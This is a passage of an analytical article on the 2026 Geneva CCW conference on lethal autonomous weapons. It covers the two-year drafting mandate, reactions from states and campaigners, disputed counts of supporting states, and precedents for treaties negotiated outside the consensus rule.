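Ukraine's support for a protocol is more surprising, given Fedorov's account of trials in Crimea with software that selects its own targets. But Ukraine risked little. Nobody had settled what the protocol would forbid, Russia could block it, and it would bind Ukraine only if Ukraine joined. Ukraine could also gain from rules that made Russia's use of drones with such software look worse, as long as its own final-stage guidance stayed legal.

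The Guardian described European and NATO states as open to a protocol, but also listed Britain, France and Germany, along with South Korea, Japan and Turkey, among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany's own proposal is better evidence of what they wanted in Geneva. It leaves the legal status open, which postpones a treaty but doesn't rule one out, so both descriptions are partly right.

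The American delegation said that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. The discussion did not make the United States more willing to accept a binding treaty.

### What the conference decided

The negotiators came out at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). They had agreed that the Group of Governmental Experts should spend 2027 and 2028 working "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary measure. Its first two sessions are scheduled for 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027.

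The mandate takes its two-year period from Peru's proposal and leaves the legal status open, as Britain, France and Germany wanted. The seven-state bloc did not get the deadline or the treaty it wanted. The United States had to accept a shorter timetable and the possibility of a protocol, though it can still block one in 2028.

The new mandate is a modest step forward from the old one, recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group now has to write the instrument itself, not just elements of one. It must also address the instrument's legal nature, although it can leave that until the end. The group will meet for ten working days over two sessions in 2027, the same as its average for the past three years.

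Diplomats have used the word "elaborate" for treaties before. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding one five years later. Some campaigners will still read the word as weaker than "negotiate", and it was probably chosen because reluctant governments found it easier to accept. The more important difference from the cybercrime mandate is that the CCW's parties have named only an instrument as their goal, not a convention.

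A treaty would need consensus at several stages. The experts must agree on a text, then on a recommendation that it be binding, and the CCW's parties must adopt it. Russia or the United States could go along with the drafting for two years and object at the last stage.

### How people read the result

Describing the events of the same Saturday morning, The Brussels Times ran the headline "UN reaches agreement" (2026), while the Guardian wrote that the talks had collapsed.

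Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference. His foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Swiss also pointed out that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate, as JURIST reported. That is a fair defence of the presidency, which could not have overruled Russia, but it doesn't show that the mandate will produce results.

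Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The parties did agree on a mandate to draft a text, but it is unclear whether that text will be legally binding, and this may not be settled before 2028.

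Stop Killer Robots complained that a "watered-down mandate" delays a ban on weapons that target people. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, said states had decided it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". This is a little unfair to the expert group, which has agreed on a description of the weapons in the past year. His colleague Anna Hehir made a stronger point about the delay. She said autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, can be easy to buy or even build, so individuals and criminal groups may have them before the experts finish. A treaty among states could restrict the factories and exports that make the weapons common, though it would not stop a criminal from building one.

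The law of armed conflict already applies to weapons that use AI to make life-and-death decisions, so NPR overstated the gap when it concluded that they would remain unregulated for at least two years.

### The count of 98 states

Campaigners and journalists often cited a count of 98 states as proof that a minority had thwarted the majority. The count comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally from the middle of the conference. JURIST describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, a broader group than the campaign's headline suggests. The Guardian reported roughly the same openness to a treaty from China.

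Other counts answer different questions:

| Count | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | October 2026 | votes for the First Committee's resolution |
| 130 | August 2026 | states that have ever expressed support for a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots |
| 98 | November 2026 | states that supported a binding instrument, or were open to one, halfway through the conference |
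| 76 | September 2026 | states in favour of moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026) |

The rise from 76 to 98 states in ten weeks may reflect new supporters, a looser test of support, or both. In September, 70 of the 76 belonged to the CCW. If the proportion was similar in November, about 90 of the convention's 128 parties were at least open to a treaty.

The count could not help under the consensus rule, but it matters for the ways around it.

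### Thirty years without a new weapons law

In November 2003, the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol V, a binding agreement on explosive remnants of war that took effect in 2006. The Guardian's statement that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years is therefore wrong if taken literally. The protocol requires parties to record where they use shells and bombs, share that information, and clear unexploded ones from territory they control after a war. Russia, China and the United States have all joined it.

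The claim is partly true. Protocol V deals mostly with what armies must do after the fighting and does not ban the use of any weapon. The CCW last restricted the use of a weapon 30 years ago, in May 1996, when it tightened its rules on landmines.

Protocol V is also a better precedent for the new mandate than the "30 years" claim suggests. Like the new mandate, the parties' December 2002 decision to negotiate "an instrument" did not say that it had to be a treaty, but they adopted a binding protocol within a year. However, the major military powers had few objections to cleaning up unexploded bombs, whereas they are all investing in autonomous weapons.

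The CCW's later attempts went badly, and Austria was in nearly the same position in 2006 as in 2026. At that year's Review Conference, its delegate, Wolfgang Petritsch, noted with concern that the parties had failed to agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines after five years of intensive work. According to the United Nations record, he was also disappointed that they had not adopted a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area.

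### Leaving the consensus rule behind

As the 2006 Review Conference ended, Norway invited the disappointed states to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. Forty-six governments endorsed the plan in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the finished treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Canada had set the precedent in October 1996. Dissatisfied with the CCW's new landmine rules, it invited other governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they did.

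Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru were among the small group of states that led the cluster munitions process. In Geneva in 2026, the first four belonged to the seven-state bloc, and Peru made its own proposal. These governments know how to run a treaty process outside the CCW, which makes their threat to do so more credible. None of them appears to have announced such a process in the two weeks after the conference.

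Human Rights Watch (2022) had already argued for such a process, giving four reasons why the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons: the parties have no common purpose, they decide by consensus, they set no deadlines, and the forum does not reliably include everyone. The new mandate partly fixes the lack of deadlines, since the group is supposed to finish in 2028. The other three problems were evident all week, including in Russia's dispute over observers and Egypt's protest.

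With 98 states at least open to a treaty, the 65 parties needed to force a conference under Article 8 of the convention are also within reach. But Article 8 provides that the conference must adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue at the conference that it still has a veto. The majority might dispute this reading, but it would have to win that argument before it could adopt a protocol over Russia's objection.

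The General Assembly offers a third route, because it can open negotiations by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly also started the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A resolution on autonomous weapons would have to set up a negotiating conference instead of encouraging the CCW to work faster. Some of the 163 states would probably not vote for that, because they may support a treaty in principle but not want to negotiate one without their most powerful ally.

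In each case, major military powers stayed out of the treaty. Russia, China, India, Israel, the United States and Ukraine never joined the treaty on cluster munitions. Russia has used these weapons heavily in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

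The ICRC (2026) still cites the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that treaties can work, and the bans have largely worked among the states that joined them. Members of the cluster munitions treaty destroyed nearly 1.5 million of the weapons. But the treaty did almost nothing for people in eastern Ukraine, because the armies fighting there had not accepted it.

States that negotiate without the military powers can write stricter rules. The Dublin treaty banned nearly all cluster munitions. CCW members spent several more years negotiating their own version, which the United States supported, and by 2011 the draft would have banned only those made before 1980. About 50 governments rejected it because they thought it would make the newer weapons look acceptable, and this time supporters of a ban used the consensus rule to block a text.

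A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise include the ban on targeting people that the September text lacks. Its effect on the war in Ukraine would depend on who joined. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, the treaty would restrict only Ukraine's army, which is defending its territory, and Ukraine's allies would be unlikely to urge it to sign. If both stayed out, the treaty could still limit what other countries build and sell. The seven states could wait until 2028 to see whether the CCW can do better, but by then many more armies may rely on the weapons they want to ban.
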